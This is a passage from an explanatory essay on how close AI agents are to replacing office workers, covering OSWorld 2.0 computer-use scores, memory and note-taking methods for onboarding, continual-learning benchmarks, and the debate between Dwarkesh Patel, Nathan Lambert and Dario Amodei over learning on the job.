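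Astra's 72.6 is a partial score from a later release of the benchmark, on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. It is fairer to compare it with the partial scores on the same subset in OpenAI's own table, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2. Astra did a little better than both, and it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

Newer results include full completion. Snorkel AI publishes the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and helped develop the benchmark. Steel.dev collects scores from several sources, including the companies that make the models.

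| System | Fully completed | Partial score | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues, June release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, via Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading, via Steel.dev |
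| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset |

Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5, both at maximum effort, without explaining why. They may come from different releases of the benchmark, since Steel.dev notes that the June and August versions differ in their tasks and grading. Even the lower result is one and a half times the best score in June. Systems with partial scores between 68 and 73 per cent have fully completed between 28 and 39 per cent of tasks, so Astra has probably completed a similar share.

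Full completion is the better measure of a drop-in worker. An expenses claim with 20 correct entries and 7 wrong ones goes back to the employee, who has to find the errors. The partial score is more relevant to an assistant, because a mostly finished claim may still save the employee time.

Costs have also fallen. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports $15.70 per task for its agent, or about $56 for each task fully completed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says Opus 5 surpassed Fable 5's best result for just over a third of the cost.

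OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but gives no OSWorld 2.0 score. The gain may have little to do with screen control, since only 34 per cent of the test's public tasks use graphical software as the main tool.

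### Why computer use lagged behind coding

Models improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding or mathematics, even though computer use ought to suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a form. Dwarkesh Patel tried to explain the slow progress in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026).

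He partly blames the data. Models are pretrained on far less good material that combines text with images or video than on plain text. Video also takes up about a million tokens an hour, so a continuous recording of a typical OSWorld 2.0 task would take 1.6 million tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold. Agents work from occasional screenshots instead and miss whatever happens in between.

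But he thinks people underrate another cause, which is that a developer can't replay a live website. To train a model on a coding task, the developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project and have an agent attempt the same change in each. If the developer sent a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would detect and block them. Even if it didn't, an item might sell out between attempts, and the developer couldn't tell whether a failure was the agent's fault. Models need this much repetition because they learn so little from each attempt.

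Yuan and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they built their benchmark. They made their own versions of 31 websites because live ones change their layout, block automated visitors and can't be reset.

Training models on copies of applications would get around the problem, and Dwarkesh Patel concedes that this may soon solve computer use. He says making the copies is slow manual work, but expects rapid progress once AI models can write faithful copies themselves. AI laboratories were already buying hand-built copies in 2025.

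The record on short tasks fits his account fairly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored as high as 53.6 per cent on coding tasks but only 14.9 on OSWorld, a gap of almost 39 points. For GPT-5.5, gentic.news reports 82.6 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 78.7 on OSWorld-Verified, a gap of about four. The tests aren't equally hard, so the remaining four points mean little, but the lag had mostly disappeared. OSWorld-Verified uses resettable virtual machines, where he would expect progress to be fastest. This doesn't prove that replay was the cause, because models also became better at reading screens and at reasoning, and laboratories rarely publish their training tasks. A better test would compare how the same agents perform on copied websites and on live ones they had never practised on.

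OSWorld 2.0 is harder to explain this way. Its websites are also replayable, yet agents failed most of its tasks, mainly because they lost track of what they were doing. Training on longer jobs in copied applications may help with that, and the rise in scores since June is encouraging. But a copy of Slack doesn't include the colleagues who use it. Dwarkesh Patel himself doubts that developers could build a simulator for running a business or winning a court case, and thinks models will have to learn such things on the job.

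### Messages and video calls

AI agents can already do some of the computer tasks the essay gives as examples. For online research, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 91.5 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Messaging colleagues is also easy, if that means only sending and receiving messages. The software agent Devin takes requests and reports back in Slack, and an agent with an email connector can send an email in one step.

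Agents are worse at noticing the messages they receive. In ten OSWorld 2.0 tasks, something changes while the agent is working, often because of a new email or chat message. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had partial scores of about 45 per cent on these tasks. In the spreadsheet task, one chat message overrode an earlier rule and another changed the budget and the choice of supplier, but agents tended to carry on with their original plan. OpenAI says Astra is better at taking in new requirements, and that in Codex it can ask a question and do other work while it waits for the answer.

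Existing products for video calls mostly take notes. Services such as Otter were already joining meetings to transcribe and summarise them before Aschenbrenner wrote his essay. A colleague in a meeting also has to follow an argument, look at a shared slide and answer before the conversation moves on. Models can already reply quickly enough in speech, since GPT-4o could answer a spoken question in about a third of a second in 2024. But the screenshot loop is much slower, and in the OSWorld 2.0 tests the harness paused for three seconds after every action. An agent asked to check a figure during a call would have to keep talking while it searched the firm's files. OSWorld 2.0 covers ten kinds of difficulty, but none involves live conversation, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could do this.

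## Onboarding through long context and saved notes

An agent that can operate a firm's software still has to learn how the firm works. Aschenbrenner hoped that a very long context window could replace a new hire's first month of onboarding, since a model can read in minutes what a person learns over weeks.

A new employee gains at least three things from that month. They learn facts about the firm, such as who approves discounts and which supplier always invoices late. They learn its ways of working, such as how much detail the finance director wants in a report. They also get better at the job itself by doing it, hearing what was wrong and trying again.

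An agent should be able to learn the facts of a job by reading, provided someone has written them down. Reading is less useful for learning how colleagues work, because they often follow conventions that nobody has recorded. Epoch AI points out that however long the model's context window is, employers would have to digitise work interactions and share them with it. Skill is even harder to learn by reading, because on day 1 the agent has no record of its own mistakes. It has to attempt the work and receive feedback first, and notes about those attempts may then improve later ones.

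### How agents carry knowledge between tasks

The methods in common use leave the model's weights, or parameters, as they are and change only the text that the model reads.

The simplest method, which Aschenbrenner suggested, is to put the handbook, old messages and past work in the context window and leave them there. The model can then connect any two parts of the material without first searching for them. But the harness has to resend all of it with every call. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra of $10 per million input tokens, a full million-token window would cost $10 per call, before any discount for repeated text.

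With retrieval, the harness keeps the documents outside the context and gives the model a search tool. An agent booking a train can search for the travel policy, and only the matching passages enter its context. This takes much less compute and works with any amount of text. Retrieval fails when nothing prompts the agent to search, for instance when the booking request doesn't mention the firm's rule about first-class tickets.

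A memory file partly fills that gap. It contains short notes that the harness adds to the context at the start of every task. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, describes keeping these notes in the context and longer documentation on disk. A note might record that the company prefers German, or just give the folder to look in.

A written skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing a tax return. The harness typically shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model opens the full text when a task needs it. Staff can write skills, and so can an agent that has worked out a procedure on its own.

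Compaction keeps a long job going by replacing old history with a summary. Each summary may leave out details, such as why an attempted repair failed, and later summaries can't recover them. If a detail had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each summary, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten (0.9¹⁰).

When OpenAI released Astra, it added a setting to Codex that lets the model carry notes from one context window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. The model can also search earlier windows, so it may find the original message if its notes omit a requirement or a test result. The setting was experimental and off by default at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

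All of these methods except the first depend on good searches or good notes. *When Memories Get Good* argues that writing notes is surprisingly difficult, because the model has to identify what information a fresh copy would lack, and then predict how that copy will interpret the note. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory often saved irrelevant details. Some models also bring up old notes when they aren't relevant.

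The essay proposes training models to write and use notes better. A model would finish a task and write notes. Fresh copies would then use the notes on a mixture of similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. The author hadn't tried this, but it is a fairly natural use of reinforcement learning.

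### How much fits, and how much of it models can use

In an analysis that uses 2025 models as examples, Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing 30-fold a year. To judge how much context an agent needs, it assumed that an office worker reads about 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000, and rounded the total up to 100,000. A month of 22 working days would then come to 2.2 million tokens, about twice what a million-token window can hold.

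A visual record needs far more tokens. At two screenshots a second and 250 tokens per screenshot, a 160-hour working month would come to 288 million.

At 30-fold growth a year, a million-token window would reach 2.2 million tokens in about three months and 288 million in about 20 months. The leading models don't seem to have kept up that pace. Million-token windows existed in mid-2024, and the longest inputs for which OpenAI gives Astra's scores are still about a million tokens. Cost is probably one reason. Epoch AI says that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but chose not to release it because it was expensive to run.

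Models have improved more clearly at using their context windows. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model must retrieve a particular one of eight very similar items hidden in a long conversation. On inputs of between 512,000 and a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8. On inputs half that length, they scored 100 and 91.5. These are OpenAI's own figures. Finding a particular item is also much easier than inferring what the finance director dislikes from a year of messages.

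Long contexts can also make a model's behaviour worse. Epoch AI cites Vending Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Models sometimes went badly off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Similarly, a chat assistant may keep returning to an earlier mistake until the user has to start a new conversation.

### Day 1 and day 30

Suppose an agent joins an accounts department. Its context window holds a million tokens, and the harness keeps half of them free for the current task. The firm's handbook takes up 200,000 tokens, which leaves 300,000 for experience. If the agent produces 100,000 tokens of history per working day, it has 2.9 million by the morning of day 30. On day 3, a colleague mentioned in a chat that one supplier, Brandt, wants payment in euros even though it invoices in pounds.

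| Method | What the agent has on day 1 | What it has on day 30 | The instruction about Brandt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context alone | The handbook | The handbook and the last three days | Lost |
| Repeated summaries | The handbook | The handbook, the last two days and a ninth successive summary of the rest | 39% chance of surviving, if each summary keeps it nine times in ten |
| Retrieval | A searchable handbook | A searchable handbook and history | Available if the agent searches for it |
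| Memory file | The handbook | The handbook and up to 290,000 tokens of notes | In the context if the agent made a note of it |
| Written skills | Procedures that staff have written | The same, plus procedures the agent has written | Available if it is in the procedure for paying suppliers |
| Notes with searchable history, as in Codex | The handbook | The handbook, the notes and a searchable history | In the context if the agent made a note of it, otherwise searchable |

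The size of the memory file comes from an illustration in *When Memories Get Good*, in which an agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each. At that rate, notes would fill the remaining space by the end of day 30. The essay calls this pessimistic, since most notes could just point to a document. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 300 working days. Notes also remain usable after a change of model, because a newer model can read and condense its predecessor's notes.

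With the better methods, the agent could probably recall more facts after a month than most new employees could. But remembering every conversation with Brandt might not make it any better at settling a disputed invoice.

### An exam with connected assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that most resembles a first month at work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders" of five assignments each, covering 89 occupational roles. In one ladder, a team's chips use an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes missing from that version, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes and checks the design's security. Finally, it writes a notice for customers, which requires rerunning tests from the second and fourth assignments on an even older chip.

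An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. Its work passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. The agent works through all 120 ladders in a fixed order. Its weights never change, but its harness can save notes and skills throughout.

Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness, which did not include Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, clearing 42.2 per cent of levels with one submission per assignment. In a separate run, agents that failed a level learned which broad checklist category they had failed and could revise their work once. Opus 5 cleared 47.7 per cent of levels in that run and finished 28 ladders (23.3 per cent). The median improvement across the 17 combinations was 5.3 percentage points.

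That improvement shows that agents can make some use of correction. It is weak evidence about whether they remember the lesson, because much of the gain may come from a second try at the same assignment.

The exam also has no condition without saved notes, so its scores don't separate learning from existing ability. An agent that learned nothing but had a constant 75 per cent chance of passing any level it reached would finish about 24 per cent of ladders (0.75⁵) and clear about 46 per cent of levels, very close to what Opus 5 achieved. But later levels have longer checklists, so an agent might have to learn something to keep its pass rate steady. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring what agents retain across ladders would require a matched run in which the harness erases its memory before each ladder.

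Even that run wouldn't completely isolate the effect of the notes, because application records carry over between levels of a ladder. An agent with no notes could still look up some of its earlier work.

The harness made a large difference. With the same six models and one revision allowed, agents cleared an average of 28.2 per cent of levels in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw. Better handling of saved experience could explain part of this gap, but the harnesses differ in many other ways.

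### What happens without the notes

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) included a condition with no memory in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text-based games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, working hard doesn't earn a player a promotion, but stealing a colleague's lunch does. Models are unlikely to have seen such rules in training, so improvement over repeated games should come mainly from experience.

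Agents played each game five or ten times in a row, and the researchers ran three such trials. They measured learning as the average score in the last few games minus the average in the first few, after converting all scores to a common scale. The table gives results for two models in harnesses that differ in what they keep from earlier games.

| What the agent keeps | Gain, Claude Opus 5 | Gain, Kimi K3 |
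|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5.1 | +0.3 |
| A full record of earlier games | +11.4 | +16.9 |
| Short lessons written after each game (Reflexion) | +11.6 | +14.8 |
| A collection of reusable reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | +12.3 | +8.3 |
| A prompt and a small program, revised after each game (EvoTest) | +9.4 | +1.8 |
| Step-by-step workflows from successful games only (Agent Workflow Memory) | +0.7 | +4.8 |

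This is good evidence that saved experience can make an agent better at a task. An agent that saves nothing should neither improve nor decline, so its figure of −5.1 suggests that differences of a few points may be chance. The gains from full records and written lessons are too large to dismiss as chance.

Full records did about as well as the more elaborate methods with Opus 5, and better with Kimi K3. Li and colleagues think this is because a summary can turn a hasty conclusion into a rule. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, EvoTest responded to one failed combination by adding an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record can go back to the evidence and revise its conclusion. But a month of office work wouldn't fit in the context window, which is a reason to prefer Codex's combination of notes and searchable originals.

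Opus 5 gained much more, 27.1 points, in Claude Code. There it could decide when to review earlier feedback or run a calculation, whereas the methods in the table follow fixed steps.

Office tasks rarely repeat exactly, so the researchers also changed the characters or layout between games while keeping the rules. In a common coding harness, Opus 5's rate of improvement fell slightly, from 4.1 to 3.5 points per game, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.9 to 2.2. Some weaker agents remembered where a successful choice had appeared on a menu and picked the same position again after the menu changed.

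One run shows the difference between knowing the rules and using them well. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which guests had to avoid which rooms, but it assigned rooms without thinking ahead and left a later guest without a safe room. In the next game, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest safe options. This is a small example of the kind of learning an employer would want, and it required no change to the model's weights.

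Li and colleagues also had between 21 and 30 students play each game. The best student on each game reached an average peak score of 84.3, slightly above the 81.8 of Opus 5 in Claude Code. But the five best students averaged 75.1, so the agent probably did better than most of the students.

### When notes don't help

Older models made poorer use of their notes. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulated an office where an agent works as a trainee. It handles several tasks with deadlines and has to search files or ask coworkers for information missing from its instructions. In the main test, the best model completed 45 per cent of the tasks.

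A separate test of learning lasted two simulated days. After the first day, the agent received feedback on each step it had missed and wrote lessons for itself. On the second day, it did the same kinds of task with different details. The average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025.

Both models improved slightly on hard tasks and did worse on easy ones. Fu and colleagues explain that an agent makes few mistakes on easy tasks, so it has few lessons to take into the second day, and those lessons may concern problems that don't come up again. The study had no comparison group of agents that kept no notes, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the notes caused.

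GPT-4o came out a month before Aschenbrenner's essay, so this result is relevant to the strong version of his argument, which concerns models of roughly GPT-4's level. A notebook alone didn't help GPT-4o overall, while Opus 5 clearly benefited from one in the games. The two tests are very different, but the contrast suggests that later training taught models to write and use notes.

Hints from a person about how to approach the problem made much more difference, raising GPT-4o's score on a selection of hard tasks from 0.24 to 0.83. A good enough hint does part of the job for the agent, so this is a generous measure of its ability. Still, the result supports Aschenbrenner's claim that the models of 2024 had abilities they weren't using. GPT-4o could do much of this work once someone explained how, but it couldn't work that out from its own mistakes.

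### An agent that trains another agent

Another model might be able to write good instructions. In *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026), one agent prepared another for a medical insurance task. The second agent had to read a simulated patient's record and complete a form requesting approval for genetic sequencing. If the record contained a disqualifying error, the agent had to stop and explain the problem.

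The trainer, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, could study 20 example cases, watch the trainee's attempts and see feedback on each one. Over 12 rounds, it could rewrite the trainee's instructions, switch its model or change its harness. Arora and Liu then tested the trainee on 180 new cases. Half of the score came from completing valid forms perfectly, and half from stopping for the right reason.

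The clearest result came from a run in which the trainer could change only the instructions. The trainee, a cheap model called GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.03 with the original prompt and 0.41 with the trainer's instructions, while its cost fell from 2.7 cents per case to 1.6. The baseline model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.32 at 93 cents per case. Luna's weights and harness stayed the same, so the instructions account for most of the gain unless this run was unusually lucky.

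The trained agent was still unreliable. It stopped for the right reason on 77 per cent of the faulty cases, but completed only 2 of the 39 valid forms without a mistake. This was partly because the forms require exact diagnostic codes from a long official list, which the trainer, lacking internet access, could not supply.

Arora and Liu also repeated one version of the procedure three times, with the same 20 examples and all three kinds of change allowed. The three agents scored 0.20, 0.32 and 0.50. One submitted 37 of the 39 valid forms, and another submitted only 2. But when they retested a single trained agent, its score hardly changed.

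An employer could use that difference by onboarding several agents, testing them all and copying the best, which it can't do with people. But it would need a large set of test cases with known answers, and few departments have one.

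## Whether learning on the job needs a new method

Even if an agent keeps good notes, its weights are the same on day 30 as on day 1. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this stops it from learning a job the way a person does. If he is right, developers would need a new method to remove one of the limits on Aschenbrenner's list, which would cast doubt on premise 3.

The missing ability is usually called continual learning, which Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. That definition doesn't require the improvement to be in the weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, also counts what an agent accumulates in its harness as continual learning. Much of the dispute with Patel is about whether text can hold what a worker learns.

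### The saxophone lesson

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending over a hundred hours trying to build language model tools for his business. He wanted them to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but he had no comparable way to improve a model.

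Patel thinks people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. Models do some of this within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it his versions. Its next suggestions were good, but when the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style. Summaries only partly helped. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the summary had left out the reason.

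He compares this to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

The saxophone suits Patel's argument unusually well because much of playing one is physical and hard to put into words. Office work is closer to text, and written lessons did raise Claude Opus 5's scores in the games that Li and colleagues designed, so notes can convey some skill. But those trials lasted at most ten games, and Patel was thinking of an editor who has worked with him for six months.

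He estimated that if AI progress stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He was also willing to bet at even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He set the date that late because he saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to existing models.

### The dilemma about practice

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel made a second argument, about the training environments that laboratories were buying. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, training them in these environments is pointless, because they could learn a program such as Excel at work. If they won't, he argued, general AI workers aren't close, because no laboratory can train a model in advance for everything that a job involves.

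He illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that an employer doesn't have to build a training programme for a human biologist each time a laboratory prepares its slides differently. A worker does a hundred such tasks a day, and they change from one day to the next.

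The dilemma overlooks the possibility that models could learn on the job but learn faster if they arrive with common skills. A new accountant who already knows Excel can concentrate on learning how the firm works. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once to use browsers and other common tools, but he argues that people underestimate how much of a job is specific to the company. The macrophage example supports him. So the spending isn't good evidence that laboratories have given up on learning at work, but it also won't produce a drop-in worker unless something else supplies the company-specific skills.

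### Is learning the main obstacle?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to the June essay with *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks Patel is wrong to want language models to resemble people. Engineers developed the Wright brothers' aeroplane into the Boeing 737 without making it more like a bird, and he expects language models to learn continually in their own way. He says developers will get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free" if they keep scaling their systems. He wrote that ChatGPT's memory had already become much better for him, and that models were very good at inferring context nobody had given them.

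However, Lambert is defending AI progress in general. He says that AGI doesn't require drop-in replacements for people, and he suggests that employers may prefer to augment human labour. His reply is therefore less useful to Aschenbrenner, whose premise 4 is that such replacements will arrive, because Lambert could be right about everything even if they never do.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's essay but not with its account of reinforcement learning. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he guessed that people at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and then adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience. He regards both as differences of degree, which were already shrinking.

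Greenblatt also thought that other weaknesses usually stopped agents first. In mid-2025 they couldn't match a software engineer given three hours for a task, typically because they got confused, and a better memory of the firm wouldn't have fixed that. For Patel's transcripts and clips, he thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably work, but nobody offered it as an easy feature.

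This was a strong reply in 2025, though it has weakened for programming as METR's time horizons have grown from hours to days. It still holds up fairly well for general office work. The agents that failed at OSWorld 2.0's long computer tasks mostly overlooked requirements or didn't check their work, mistakes a person would avoid even on the first day.

Another commenter, who had helped write the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028. The commenter expected AI systems to automate AI research around then and to find the missing method quickly. In the meantime, developers might fine-tune a model every week, and eventually every day, on records of real work. In his December essay, Patel dismisses the idea that automated researchers could solve the problem, because he finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would work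 out an algorithm that people have failed to find for most of a century. His dismissal seems too quick, since a researcher can study an ability without having it, but it is fair to ask how a system that learns poorly from experience would do years of original research.

### Could a long context be enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended a version of Aschenbrenner's original proposal on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that training already gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning, where a model learns from the text in front of it, is like a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought that broad knowledge and in-context learning "may just be enough" for the very capable systems he expects, though he wasn't sure.

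Amodei used coding as evidence, saying that unfamiliarity with a user's project was not high on the list of complaints about Claude Code. Patel replied that programming has an unusual advantage, because the code records most of what a newcomer must learn. Amodei took this as support for his view, because it meant the model could read at once what a new engineer spends six months learning. They are probably both right, and their disagreement is about how many other jobs leave such a complete record.

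Patel asked when he would be equally happy with a human editor or an AI, if each had worked with him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years and called it roughly a 50/50 hunch. The AI would study past interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and would ask the staff questions. Amodei added that Anthropic was also working on getting a single model to learn on the job, and that this had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

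The fullest case for relying on notes is the LessWrong essay *Prosaic Continual Learning*, also titled *When Memories Get Good*. It distinguishes a worker's knowledge from its intelligence. Notes and documents can supply the knowledge, while greater intelligence comes from the next model, which arrives within months and inherits the notes. People need lasting changes in the brain partly because their working memory holds only about ten items, whereas a model's context window holds several books. The essay also argues that if the time between models shrank from 50 days to an hour, the process would in practice be the same as a model updating its own weights.

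That covers facts and general ability, but not a skill specific to one job. The next model won't have trained on Patel's audience, so it will have to rely on the notes to understand that audience, as its predecessor did. The author still expects notes to be enough for most practical purposes.

### What 500 days of experience would take up

Amodei described longer contexts as an engineering problem, largely because of memory. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a KV (key-value) cache so that it can refer back to the text without processing it again. In his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the cache's size for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, as 320 kilobytes per token.

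Suppose an agent keeps everything that an office worker reads in 500 working days, or about two years, at Epoch AI's figure of 30,000 tokens a day:

500 × 30,000 = 15 million tokens

15 million × 320 KB = 4.8 terabytes

The model's 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, so the agent's history would be 34 times the size of the model. An NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack, which links 72 chips, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the model and two such histories. If the agent also kept the 60,000 tokens a day that Epoch AI allows for thinking, a single history would fill the rack.

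Llama 3 is an old model, and newer methods need much less memory. Developers can compact the cache or have the model read only part of it at each step. A tenfold saving would cut the 4.8 terabytes to 480 gigabytes, which is expensive for one worker but not absurd. Patel himself doubts that model design is the fundamental bottleneck.

Patel also objects to keeping everything because he thinks compression helps a learner by forcing out detail and leaving general principles. He notes that people who remember everything can have trouble with abstraction. Training compresses what a model learns far more than the cache does. Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token (70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion). The cache uses about 35 million times as much per token.

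Longer histories may also bring smaller and smaller gains. A reader of the June essay, who had worked on the problem for nearly three years, agreed that the natural solution is to treat a worker's whole career as one session. But the reader found that the first few examples in a context help a lot and later ones add little, so model designs would have to improve first.

### Putting a lesson into the weights

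The LessWrong essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is more hopeful about learning through the weights. It suggests that this might also let a model form new concepts, whereas in-context learning probably mostly recombines concepts the model already has.

The obvious way to do it is to fine-tune the model on a record of its work. Let θ stand for the weights and L_new for the model's error on the new material. Each training step makes a small change in the direction that reduces this error:

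θ ← θ − η∇L_new

Here η sets the size of the step and ∇L_new is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. The same weights also produce everything else the model can do, so the step affects older tasks too. To a first approximation, it changes the error on an older task by −η(∇L_old · ∇L_new). The old task improves if the two gradients point in similar directions and gets worse if they point in opposing ones. Training measures only the new error, so it does not detect the decline. Over many steps the model can lose the old skill altogether, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

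Developers have partial remedies. They can mix old material with the new, so that training also penalizes errors on the old material. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, Google's Vertex AI already lets customers adapt Gemini models this way. LoRA works well for small adjustments but poorly for large changes in skill.

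A single job also produces very little data. The coding product Cursor has a model called Tab that does update its weights from use, by learning which suggested edits people accept. Patel says Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with that same objective. A bookkeeper who processes 100 invoices a day would need about 16,000 years to produce as many examples as Tab gets in one day. The LessWrong author who favours notes says that fine-tuning on a month of one firm's work might bring out knowledge the model already has, but can't reliably teach it anything new.

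Fine-tuning on a transcript also sets the wrong goal. An employee improves by remembering a few useful lessons, not by being able to recite every email. On-policy self-distillation, which Patel considers more promising, tries to extract the lessons. Take the agent in the accounts department, which has learned that the supplier Brandt wants payment in euros:

1. At the end of a session, the developer keeps two versions of the same model. The teacher has the whole session in its context, including the message about Brandt. The student is the plain model with no session to read.
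2. The student receives a task, such as preparing a payment to Brandt, and writes its own attempt.
3. At each token, the developer compares the probabilities that the two versions give to what could come next. When the currency comes up, the student may favour pounds while the teacher strongly favours euros.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After enough attempts, the student should choose euros without having read the message.

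If x is the task, c the session and y₁, …, yₙ the student's attempt, training reduces the sum over t of

D( p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), p(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The only difference between the two sides is c, so the update concentrates on what the session changed.

This method needs no automatic check of the result, so it suits work that a program can't mark. It also gives the developer a comparison at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one score for an entire attempt. Patel expects the update to disturb other skills less than fine-tuning on a transcript would, because the student is trained on text it generated itself.

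The comparisons become less useful once the student makes a serious mistake, because the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from that point. The method also can't teach anything that the teacher didn't learn in context. If the agent drew the wrong conclusion from Brandt's message, training would put that conclusion in the weights.

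Patel's more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is that a model could build a simulation of its workplace and rehearse there. He cites EfficientZero, a program that probably beats a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each has played for two hours. The program plays through dozens of imagined moves for every real one. A firm is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, so dreaming may be less useful in the jobs that most need it.

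### Eight methods on one small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington and colleagues, July 2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, rewrite the model's instructions or a written playbook. Two others train on examples, through plain fine-tuning or a form of self-distillation called SDFT. GRPO and SDPO use reinforcement learning, and SDPO adds self-distillation. The last two compress context into a small add-on or into temporary weight changes.

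The model first learned three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40 per cent during the finance stage, then fell nearly all the way back once the model moved on to biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

Harrington and colleagues then tested whether the model could replace outdated facts. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and trained the model on 500 facts that had changed between one copy and the next. They also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most new facts, but it scored only 0.24 out of 1 on them, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell further, from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO made a smaller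 gain, 1.6 points above the starting level on average, but the model kept what it already knew.

The ranking changed again when the model had to predict whether a company's shares would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. The model trained on one year's reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. GRPO got worse because the signal was so noisy that GRPO often reinforced lucky guesses. With SDFT, accuracy on years the model hadn't yet seen rose from around chance to about 62 per cent. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because fewer unseen years remained as training went on, and a general rise or fall in the market could have affected it.

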